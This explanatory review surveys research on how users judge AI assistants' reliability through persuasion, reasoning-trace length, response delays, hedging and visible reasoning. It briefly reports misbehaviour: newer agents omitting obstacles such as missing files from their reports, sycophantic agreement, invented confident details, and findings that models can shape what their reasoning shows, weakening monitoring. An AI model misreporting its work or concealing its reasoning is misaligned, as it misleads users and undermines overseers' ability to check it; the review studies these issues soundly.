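The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The researchers recruited American adults online and had some of them play the advisor, with the same instructions to argue for a set answer. The people receiving advice saw the correct answer after each conversation but were not told whether their advisor was a person or an AI.

Across all five conversations, participants ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 65% of the time, including conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. Among people who disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and human advisors persuaded 50%. A good record helped only GPT-5. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, which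 is too close to count as a real difference.

The human advisors may have persuaded fewer people because their doubt showed. They often had reason to doubt, since on 48% of the questions they had to argue against the answer they had first given. Human advisors conceded in 6.4% of conversations, while GPT-5 never conceded in 702. In the fifth conversation, human advisors did worst when they had to defend a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, persuading only 26% of people.

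Other results don't fit this explanation. In the fifth conversation, human advisors did about as well arguing against their own first answer (48%) as for it (50%). Visible doubt should also have hurt advisors who had first chosen the false answer and then had to defend the true one, but they persuaded 74%, compared with 56% when advisors defended a true answer they had chosen themselves.

They also had few ways to show doubt. Everyone communicated by text, so nobody could hear a sigh or see a puzzled face. The researchers delayed GPT-5's replies by a tenth of a second per character, and the typical gap between messages was 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 32 for people. Human advisors could still have hedged in their wording, but hedging was not among the 14 conversation features the researchers coded.

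GPT-5 and the human advisors differed in several other ways that could explain the result:

| | GPT-5 | Human advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical message length | 237 characters | 56 characters |
| Conversations that used mathematics | 59% | 13% |
| Said something false while defending a true answer | 5% | 35% |

One human advisor defended a true answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An advisor who argues like that will probably get little credit for being right, however sure they sound. The human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions, and they wrote only a quarter as much as the AI advisors.

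People's beliefs about who was advising them may also have mattered, because 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. But about half of those with a human advisor also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were not reliably easier to persuade (51%) than the others with a human advisor (47%).

Jones and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of doubt, which would require giving people the same arguments with and without signs of hesitation. Better knowledge and fuller explanations are at least as plausible a reason for GPT-5's advantage as any effect of doubt.

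### When do users question an assistant?

Biswas and Lin studied records of real conversations, in which nobody had set the users a task. They found that users visibly questioned 28.7% of checkable answers, and they also looked at what came before the questioning. They distinguished checking, such as asking for a source, from challenging, such as telling the assistant it had made a mistake.

An assistant's expressions of uncertainty made little difference to how users reacted. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. After refusals, these ratios were 83% and 109% higher. Features of the answer such as hedges, links and disclaimers predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The topic, the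 type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it a little better, scoring 0.59.

Questioning also varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, Biswas and Lin found that users in the top tenth questioned about 71% of the answers or more. Technical help conversations reached this level most often (14%, compared with 5% for writing). One likely reason is that a programmer finds out quickly when a suggested fix doesn't work.

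The answers also gave users little they could check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users who wanted to see the evidence would usually have had to ask for it or look elsewhere.

These records show how often users questioned answers, but not whether they questioned the incorrect ones. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, which the paper calls the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

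The 79% figure exaggerates how often people are fooled. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later chance to object. Some of these users may have spotted the mistake and left. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem after 50% of failures, which is still high.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the old questions. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. That second finding is weak evidence about today's users, because no user read the new answers or could reply to them.

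Some users catch more failures than others. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the assistant. The most skilled users ran into failures in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, partly because skilled users brought harder tasks. But 59% of the failures in the most skilled users' conversations were visible there, compared with 12% for the least skilled. This difference in visibility is partly circular, because Potts and Sudhof counted refining and critically assessing answers as signs of skill, and doing those things naturally makes more failures visible.

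Users seem to question polished work less. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the assistant Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question its reasoning (3.1 points). They may have trusted the work because it looked finished, cared less about factual accuracy in that kind of task, or tested the result elsewhere. For example, someone can run a program Claude wrote to see whether it works, and the chat record won't show that test. The nurse can't test two tidy paragraphs about a drip that way.

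## Does an AI assistant give any honest sign of difficulty?

The nurse could judge her colleague by his effort, hesitation, fatigue and reluctance. An AI assistant doesn't sigh or yawn, but it might still behave differently when a question is hard. The best candidate for a sign of difficulty is the length of the reasoning trace that many models write before answering.

### Do models write more when people think for longer?

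In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared the length of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with the time people took on the same problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the results. Within a single kind of task, the average correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the averages for seven kinds of task, it was 0.97. The second figure is based on only seven points and mostly shows that the kinds of task that take people longest also produce the longest traces. The first figure is more relevant to the nurse, who wants to know whether one drug question is harder than another.

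Some later studies found a weaker correlation between trace length and human time. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation*, Wang (2026) looked at 400 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a pattern on a grid. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. Even at 0.30, the puzzles' ranking by human time accounts for only about 9% of the variation in their ranking by trace length.

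*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested everyday explanations instead. For each of 160 items, participants (120 in total) chose the better of two explanations for an event. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. After controlling for item length, the correlations between human and model effort ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning mode but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

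A single trace, which is all a user normally gets, is also a noisy measure. Arthur had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer every item 25 times with some randomness in its choice of words. The average trace length correlated with human times at 0.55, compared with 0.41 for a single run without randomness, and the correlation took 19 runs to settle.

Researchers disagree about what these correlations show. According to Hu and Wang's summary, Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write long traces even for "2 + 2", and that raising a model's effort setting hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. They concluded that trace length may be a habit from training. Hu argued separately that a trace may help the model produce its later text without accurately recording the computation. De Varda and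 colleagues replied that the match with human times is real and needs explaining, whatever mechanism produces it.

Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort, and the match with human times was almost the same at each setting. This was a weak test, because on some tasks the setting hardly changed the length of the traces. Their arithmetic results are more informative. When they compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers versus three, the harder version produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of the differences were too small to be reliable, but a model that was only padding its answers would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

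Most of this dispute makes little difference to the nurse. She needs the assistant's traces to be longer when its answers are less reliable, whether or not it thinks as a person does. Hu and Wang report a relevant earlier experiment with models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. The imitators still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Copied effort seems to be less informative for models too.

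### Are longer traces more often wrong?

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three open models on four sets of 1,000 questions, on subjects including mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. Depending on the set, the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for a right one. But the lengths overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen wrong answer would have a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

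Answer length is a much better warning sign of errors in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 150 competition mathematics problems, three times each, and sorted each model's 450 answers into ten equal groups by length. The last column of this table, calculated from those results, gives the share of a model's errors that someone would catch by checking only the longest fifth of its answers. Checking a random fifth would catch 20%.

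| | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Errors caught in the longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 91% | 24% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 84% | 25% |

For DeepSeek-R1, a very long trace is a good reason to check the answer. For Qwen3, checking the longest answers is hardly better than choosing at random. A user would also need to know what counts as long for a particular model. DeepSeek-R1's second-longest tenth averaged about 2,600 words and was right 62% of the time, but a trace of that length was ordinary for Qwen3. (The researchers also set a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. If some of DeepSeek-R1's longest traces hit the limit before reaching an answer, the drop to 44% exaggerates the effect.)

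Length is a rough guide partly because much of the text may be unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces short at different points and made the model answer immediately. On average, models did not need the last 61% to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and problem set. For QwQ and Qwen3, the first step alone was enough in more than half of the correct traces. Some of the remaining steps may have been checks that would have caught an error on another problem.

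Zhai and colleagues trace the extra text to how companies train these models. In their mathematical model, training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for length. Another attempt might turn a failure into a success and can't lower the reward, so stopping before reaching the solution is never the better choice. The proof assumes that further reasoning can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, which sometimes happens in real models. But it explains why long traces are not a costly signal in Spence's sense, since under this kind of training a model loses no reward by writing more.

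A model's trace can also be long when the question is easy. Braun and colleagues took 24 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled the model's trace with counting ("1, 2, 3...") for up to 20,000 tokens. They checked that the model still gave the same answer each time. Trace length therefore doesn't indicate difficulty in the way that a yawn may indicate tiredness.

### The same puzzle, solved and failed

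Working longer on a problem can be a sign of success in people but of failure in models. In Wang's comparison, people who solved a visual puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it. When different models attempted the same puzzle, the failed traces were about 26% longer than the successful ones.

Some of the people who failed had probably given up early. The fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep writing without reaching a solution. If that pattern holds more widely, the nurse has reason to trust her colleague more when he keeps working on her question, but a long trace is no reason to trust an assistant more.

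The pattern does not always hold. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people, right answers went with longer traces on a set of problems about how things relate to each other. Each model made only five to eight errors on that set, so neither pattern is certain. On the visual puzzles, the model QwQ failed 380 times out of 400, so users would have had good reason to distrust every answer, whatever its length.

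Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well the length of a model's reasoning separates right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics problems that called for a worked answer, the scores for eight models ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions they ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. On one of the mathematics sets, length separated the answers just as well for models that don't write a separate reasoning trace, because the length of their ordinary working varied too.

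Length was less useful for all eight models when Althoubi moved from that mathematics set to the other tests. Its scores fell by 0.08 to 0.22, and for most of the models no other sign's score fell further. A question about two drugs in a drip is very different from competition mathematics, so the nurse shouldn't expect the higher scores to apply. Most of these studies also use open models, because researchers can read their full traces, and the leading commercial assistants may behave differently.

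### "Wait", "hmm" and "maybe"

Traces contain many phrases that would signal hesitation in a person. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the test, while comparable models without reasoning training did so in 4% to 28%. Across all the models, answers that expressed doubt were correct less often, by 14 percentage points on text questions and 16 on questions with images.

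The researchers also had one small model answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each. In reasoning mode, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between attempts at the same problem with and without doubt. Doubt in a trace may therefore show that a question is hard without showing whether the model got it wrong this time. That could still help the nurse, since she doesn't know how hard her question is. But the larger differences of 14 and 16 points combine results from different models and tests, so they may exist partly because weaker models expressed more doubt.

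Corrections were a better sign. On the same problems, attempts in which the model revised an earlier step were right 27 percentage points more often. A "wait" may therefore be a good sign only if it leads to a correction. However, GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled the traces, which may have influenced what it counted as a correction.

Counting words that express doubt doesn't work well. For all three models, Braun and colleagues found that the number of different uncertainty words in a trace separated wrong answers from right ones less well than length alone did. Althoubi found that counting phrases such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" gave a score of 0.81 for one model on mathematics. But longer traces have room for more of these words, and once he removed the effect of length, the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

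Wang found that failed traces on the visual puzzles contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than successful ones of similar length. On the problems about relations, failed traces instead contained more repetition. A reader would have to know which sign to look for on each kind of question.

A model may contain better information about its uncertainty than its words show. Braun and colleagues measured how far the numbers a model computes internally as it writes pointed towards words such as "uncertain" and away from words such as "certain". They combined this with how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. The combined score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 71% of the time, compared with 69% for trace length. Among traces of similar length, the figure for the combined score was still about 69%, while the figure for length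 fell to 52%. When the researchers artificially pushed the internal numbers towards uncertainty, the model began to hesitate even over simple questions. Ordinary users can't see these measurements, but a company could choose to display them.

### Asking the same question again

Users can produce one useful sign themselves by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Althoubi had each model answer every problem eight times. For one small reasoning model, agreement between the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.92 on one mathematics set and 0.81 on the other tests.

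Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When Althoubi tested the same model with its reasoning mode on and off on that mathematics set, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Eight matching answers from one model are therefore weaker evidence than eight matching opinions formed independently.

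### Why the wait is noisier than the trace

Some assistants hide the trace or show only a summary, which leaves the user with latency, the time before the reply starts, as a sign of difficulty. Latency depends on the length of the trace and on how fast the company's computers produce it. Suppose an easy question needs a trace of 500 tokens and a hard one needs 1,500. Both take 10 seconds if a busy server handles the easy question at 50 tokens a second and a faster chip handles the hard one at 150. If the assistant also searches the web, the wait includes other sites' response times.

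The wait also depends on the effort setting, which a user or company can choose in advance. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. At higher effort, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much before answering, with almost no change in accuracy. When a model is recalling facts, a longer wait may therefore reflect only a higher setting. A careful person also takes longer over every question, but in the drift-diffusion model that extra care makes the answers more accurate.

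Even the reasoning trace may become a less useful sign of difficulty as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can do difficult work without writing it down, a short trace is no longer a sign that the question was easy. The institute also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, which makes the trace easier to fake.

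### Long conversations instead of long shifts

A long conversation is a model's closest equivalent to a long shift. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software has to drop or shorten part of it. Coding assistants often use compaction, in which the model replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary.

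When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it acknowledged that the summaries made each time the context window fills up can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In a long debugging session, a model that has lost that detail might try the same fix again. To address this, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes that carry over. OpenAI has a reason to stress the problem its new feature solves, but the mechanism is plausible because a summary has to leave something out.

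Unlike tiredness, this decline depends on the amount of text rather than the hour, so an assistant may be less reliable at noon in a long conversation than at 3 a.m. in a new one. It also need not affect the assistant's tone, whereas the colleague's tiredness is visible. A model writes its next reply from whatever text it has, so if a summary has dropped the patient's kidney disease, the reply can be just as fluent as one that takes it into account, with no visible sign that the fact is missing.

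A model's tone can even become more confident while its answer stays wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's answer about when a researcher received an honour starts with "maybe in 2005", adds invented supporting details, and ends up "fairly sure" of a wrong date. This happened within a single answer rather than a long conversation, but it suggests that more text can make a model sound surer without adding new information.

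The nurse can check for lost information by asking the assistant to list the facts about the patient that it is relying on. Or she can start a new conversation and state the facts again.

### Refusing, doubting and agreeing

An assistant can seem reluctant for reasons unrelated to doubt. If a nurse asks for a dose and the assistant declines because its maker restricts medical advice, the nurse learns nothing about how hard the question was, and the assistant might have answered it correctly. By contrast, "I don't know" can reflect whether the model is likely to get the answer right.

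Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" can be a useful sign of difficulty, but that longer reasoning can remove it. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". On a set of short factual questions, raising the effort setting increased GPT-OSS-20B's rate of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, with no consistent gain in accuracy. In 95% of the new errors, the model had said "I don't know" at the lower setting, so that response had been a good sign that it would get those questions wrong.

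More reasoning had the opposite effect on xAI's Grok-3 mini, which made fewer errors at higher effort. In 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model had switched to "I don't know" rather than to the right answer. How often a model answers "I don't know" also depends on its instructions. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, both declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped that instruction for those two models. An assistant's designers can therefore make it seem much more or less modest without changing its knowledge.

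Agreeableness makes an assistant's doubts harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant takes back its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" If it would do so 60% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, it is responding to pressure, and the retraction is not evidence that the answer was wrong. A colleague who backed down that easily would soon become known for it, but many users never find out whether the assistant's first answer was right.

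Some invented numbers show how to allow for an agreeable assistant. A user is right 70% of the time and tells the assistant what she thinks before asking. The assistant agrees with 95% of her right opinions and 60% of her wrong ones. Out of 1,000 opinions:

| | User is right | User is wrong | Chance that the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| Assistant disagrees | 35 | 120 | 23% |

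The assistant's agreement raises the chance that the nurse is right only from 70% to 79%, but its disagreement lowers it to 23%. An agreeable assistant's objections therefore deserve much more attention than its support. They resemble a mechanic's advice against a new gearbox, except that the assistant gives up no money by disagreeing. Its objections are informative only because it rarely objects when the user is right. The nurse can avoid part of the problem if she asks whether the two drugs can go through the same drip and doesn't first say that she thinks they can.

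### Obstacles that the assistant doesn't mention

When a nurse's colleague says he couldn't find the reference book and is answering from memory, she learns something she might not have picked up from his tone. AI assistants that work with files and other software often run into similar obstacles, and reporting a missing file is one of the most useful signs of difficulty they could give. The user learns what went wrong, which a "maybe" would not reveal, and can often confirm it.

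Newer models don't always get better at reporting difficulty. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This happened even though the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests.

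The omission is hard to notice, because a report based on nine files can look as finished as one based on ten. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so developers can change the behaviour without building a new model. Users can also ask an assistant which files it opened, which steps failed and what it did instead. The assistant can still give a false answer as easily as a true one, but the user can check a list of files against the folder.

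## How do people interpret an AI's pauses, fillers and visible reasoning?

If an assistant takes twenty seconds to answer the nurse's question about the drip, she can't tell from the delay whether the question was hard, but she will probably form an impression anyway. In the experiments on delay described here, the researchers set the delays, so a slow answer was as likely to be right as a fast one. People still drew conclusions from the delays, and these conclusions were opposite in different experiments.

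### Slow forecasts from people and from algorithms

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, people imagined working as a university admissions officer or a sales officer and consulting either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. Each person read six forecasts. Three arrived "immediately" or within seconds, and three "after a long pause" or something similar. People thought the slow forecasts were more accurate than the quick ones when they came from the colleague, but less accurate when they came from the algorithm.

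In the third study, 486 people also rated the effort behind each forecast and said whether forecasting sales was easy or difficult. Most of them thought it was difficult for a person (81%) but easy for an algorithm (79%). These are their average ratings of accuracy, out of 7:

| | Quick forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

People believed that both the colleague and the algorithm had put more effort into the slow forecasts. They gave the colleague credit for this effort, but the algorithm's effort didn't affect how accurate they thought it was. That explains why slowness didn't help the algorithm, but not why it hurt slightly. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may assume that a slow program is faulty, but they did not test this.

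The algorithm's penalty was small, at 0.22 points in the table, compared with the colleague's gain of 1.51 points. In standardised units, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, the penalty was mostly between 0.11 and 0.39, and the gain was as high as 0.85.

In another study, the penalty for slowness grew with experience. 236 people rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. The slow algorithm's ratings were 0.44 points lower than the fast one's on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last.

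People also favoured fast predictions when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw how many seconds each football prediction had taken (roughly 1 to 3, or 11 to 13). They then chose three predictions that would earn them a bonus if they came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected if people had no preference. Americans, who knew less about English football, favoured fast predictions more strongly than British participants (67.6% compared with 59.3%). People seem to rely more on speed when they are less able to judge the prediction itself.

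Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty directly. Participants learned that a forecast was easy because nine or ten useful facts were available, or very difficult because there were only one or two. When the task was difficult, people judged slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones, and this effect did not reliably differ between the colleague and the algorithm. But overall, slowness still helped the colleague more than the algorithm, so beliefs about difficulty can't fully explain the difference.

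### Waiting for a chatbot

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that slower replies could improve people's impressions of a chatbot. In the study, 240 American adults used OpenAI's GPT-4o for either three writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming an artist. Depending on their group, participants waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to begin. A pulsing cursor appeared during the wait, with no label saying that the assistant was thinking.

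| Wait before each reply | Thoughtfulness of replies (out of 7) | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

Usefulness ratings were highest after the 9-second wait, at 6.44 compared with 6.19 after the 2-second wait. The 20-second group's ratings did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the information or on whether the replies met their expectations.

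Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, 31% thought the assistant was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet connection had dropped. Those who thought the assistant was thinking were mostly wrong, because the software was holding back a reply that GPT-4o had already started.

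NYU's student newspaper, WSN (2026), made two errors in reporting that people rated slower responses as more useful and intelligent "despite identical output across conditions". The output differed because each participant typed their own messages in a live conversation with the model, and the seven ratings of the replies didn't include intelligence.

The difference matters because a delay can change what people type, and a fuller message often gets a better reply. Twelve participants said they had changed how they used the assistant, for example by putting more information into each message, and seven of them were in the 20-second group. Otherwise, random assignment should have made the replies about equally good in each group, and people sent about as many messages whatever the wait. But Tan and colleagues compared people's ratings of the replies, not the quality of the replies. They also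 excluded 63 people whose actual waits were too long, about a fifth of those with usable records, which makes random assignment a weaker guarantee that the groups were comparable.

### Why did slowness hurt one machine and help another?

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. A delay made GPT-4o seem more thoughtful, which is similar to people thinking that StatCast had put more effort into its slow forecasts. The delay did not make GPT-4o seem more trustworthy, which is closer to a judgment of accuracy. In both cases, people thought a slow machine had worked harder but did not conclude that it was more likely to be right.

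The ratings of usefulness are harder to reconcile, but they are weaker evidence. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings. If waiting affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for usefulness.

The task may also matter. People expect a computer to calculate instantly, and forecasting sales from figures looks like calculation, whereas improving a delicate letter to a friend does not. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* summarises twelve experiments with 6,971 people that support this explanation. Participants appreciated an AI more when it was slow to resolve a moral trade-off than when it was slow to resolve a non-moral one with the same structure. A pause may therefore seem appropriate before an AI decides who gets a scarce drug, but not before it decides how to fill a warehouse.

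Another possible explanation is that people have learned to expect better answers from a machine that takes longer. In 2020, few people had used a program with a slow mode that was supposed to give better answers. Companies have since begun offering customers a choice between quick replies and longer reasoning. Everyone in Tan and colleagues' experiment used AI assistants at least once a month, so many of them may have seen this choice. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the StatCast studies with people who regularly use reasoning models.

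StatCast's users read that a forecast had been slow, while GPT-4o's users waited for theirs. Most of StatCast's users could compare fast and slow forecasts from the same source. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first forecast each person saw in those studies, the algorithm's speed made no difference. A single delay may mean little to someone who doesn't know how long the machine usually takes.

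### What speed are people used to?

Two chatbot experiments suggest that the same delay can have opposite effects on different users. In a laboratory experiment at a European university, 202 student volunteers asked a chatbot to help them find a cheaper phone plan. It replied either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. They then rated its social presence, the sense of warmth and human contact in the conversation, out of 7:

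| | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used a chatbot | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delaying the chatbot's replies made it feel more human to new users and less human to experienced ones. The averages across all users were almost the same (3.71 and 3.76), so on their own they would have suggested that the delay had no effect. New users probably expected the pace of texting a person, while experienced users knew that chatbots could answer at once. Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered too quickly, but the same change might have annoyed customers who were used to chatbots.

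*The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) compared two age groups. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with a companion bot based on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Some got quick replies and others waited 10 to 60 seconds. Among people aged 18 to 23, average satisfaction was 4.11 out of 7 with quick replies and 3.29 with slow ones. Among those aged 56 to 81, it was 3.89 with quick replies and 4.20 with slow ones.

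Wang and Lo's results suggest that the delay put off younger people and did not clearly affect older ones. Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred the delay, but the gap in satisfaction is small enough to be due to chance, and older adults were no more willing to keep using the slow bot. The difference between age groups may also reflect experience, because the younger participants had probably grown up with faster messaging.

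Both experiments measured how pleasant or human a chatbot felt, not whether people believed its answers. They do show that people can interpret the same delay differently. Two seconds can feel slow to a user who expects an instant reply, while twenty seconds can feel normal to someone who has turned on a reasoning mode.

### "Hmm, let me think"

In spoken conversation, people usually reply in under a second, so a silence that would go unnoticed in a chat window can feel awkward. Some designers fill the silence with human-like filler sounds. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 54 people in virtual reality. Each person talked to nine characters voiced by a language model, including a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer.

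The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. While the user waited, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or touched its head and said something like "Hmm, let's see". When a character did nothing, people rated it less competent and less engaging after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5, and felt more uncomfortable. The 6.5-second wait is shorter than the nine seconds that seemed to help GPT-4o in text.

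The human-like fillers made the two longer waits seem shorter, while the loading icon had no reliable effect. But a character that said "Hmm" did not seem reliably more competent than one that said nothing, at any length of delay. When asked about future systems, 35 of the 54 people ranked the human-like fillers first, and most people's favourite character was one of the fast ones. People may like a filler because it makes a wait more bearable, without thinking any better of the answer.

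In another experiment, hesitation did affect judgments of competence. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game in which 56 Irish participants took turns with a computer voice. One partner described a picture of a common object, such as a hammer, and the other picked it from a grid. The voice began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for 26 people and spoke fluently for the other 30.

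Participants rated the voice's competence and dependability before and after the game. The two voices' ratings started out about equal, but the fluent voice's fell after the game while the hesitant voice's stayed the same. The hesitations carried no information, because the researchers had recorded them in advance and used them for only one group. Participants never learned whether they had picked the right pictures, so they had little else to judge the voice by.

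Jacka and colleagues had expected hesitation to make the voice seem less competent. They suggest hesitation suited the game, where some uncertainty seemed natural because each partner could see pictures hidden from the other. The groups did not differ reliably in how human they rated the voice, so "uh" doesn't seem to have helped by making it more lifelike. The groups were small, and the result needs repeating.

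Other experiments have had different results. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent and likeable, but longer ones such as "let me think", combined with a gesture, did not. Brennan and Williams found that a filled pause makes listeners doubt a person's answer. A listener might doubt one hesitant answer and still think well of a speaker who seems to know when to hesitate. The computer voice could not judge when to hesitate, but its listeners had no way to find that out.

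### Does visible reasoning help people judge an answer?

Many assistants show some or all of a reasoning trace, which gives users more to judge than a pause does but can also lead them to ignore what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. They decided whether to hire each candidate, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions but never learned which were correct.

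For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI knew only the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. The table shows how often their final decisions agreed with the AI:

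| What people saw | Same information as the AI | More information than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less often when they had information it lacked, but seeing its reasoning made them more likely to stick with its recommendation. The effect was modest, at less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. Extensive reasoning, with three lines of argument, was no more persuasive than brief reasoning with one.

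The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2% for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2% for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0% for those who saw extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because visible reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 decisions, when following the AI was a good idea, which left them less room to improve. The higher agreement in the second half is clearer evidence of the problem.

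The nurse is often in the same position as these managers. She may know that the patient reacted badly to one of the drugs last year but not have told the assistant. Reading two paragraphs of careful reasoning about the drugs in general could lead her to give that fact too little weight.

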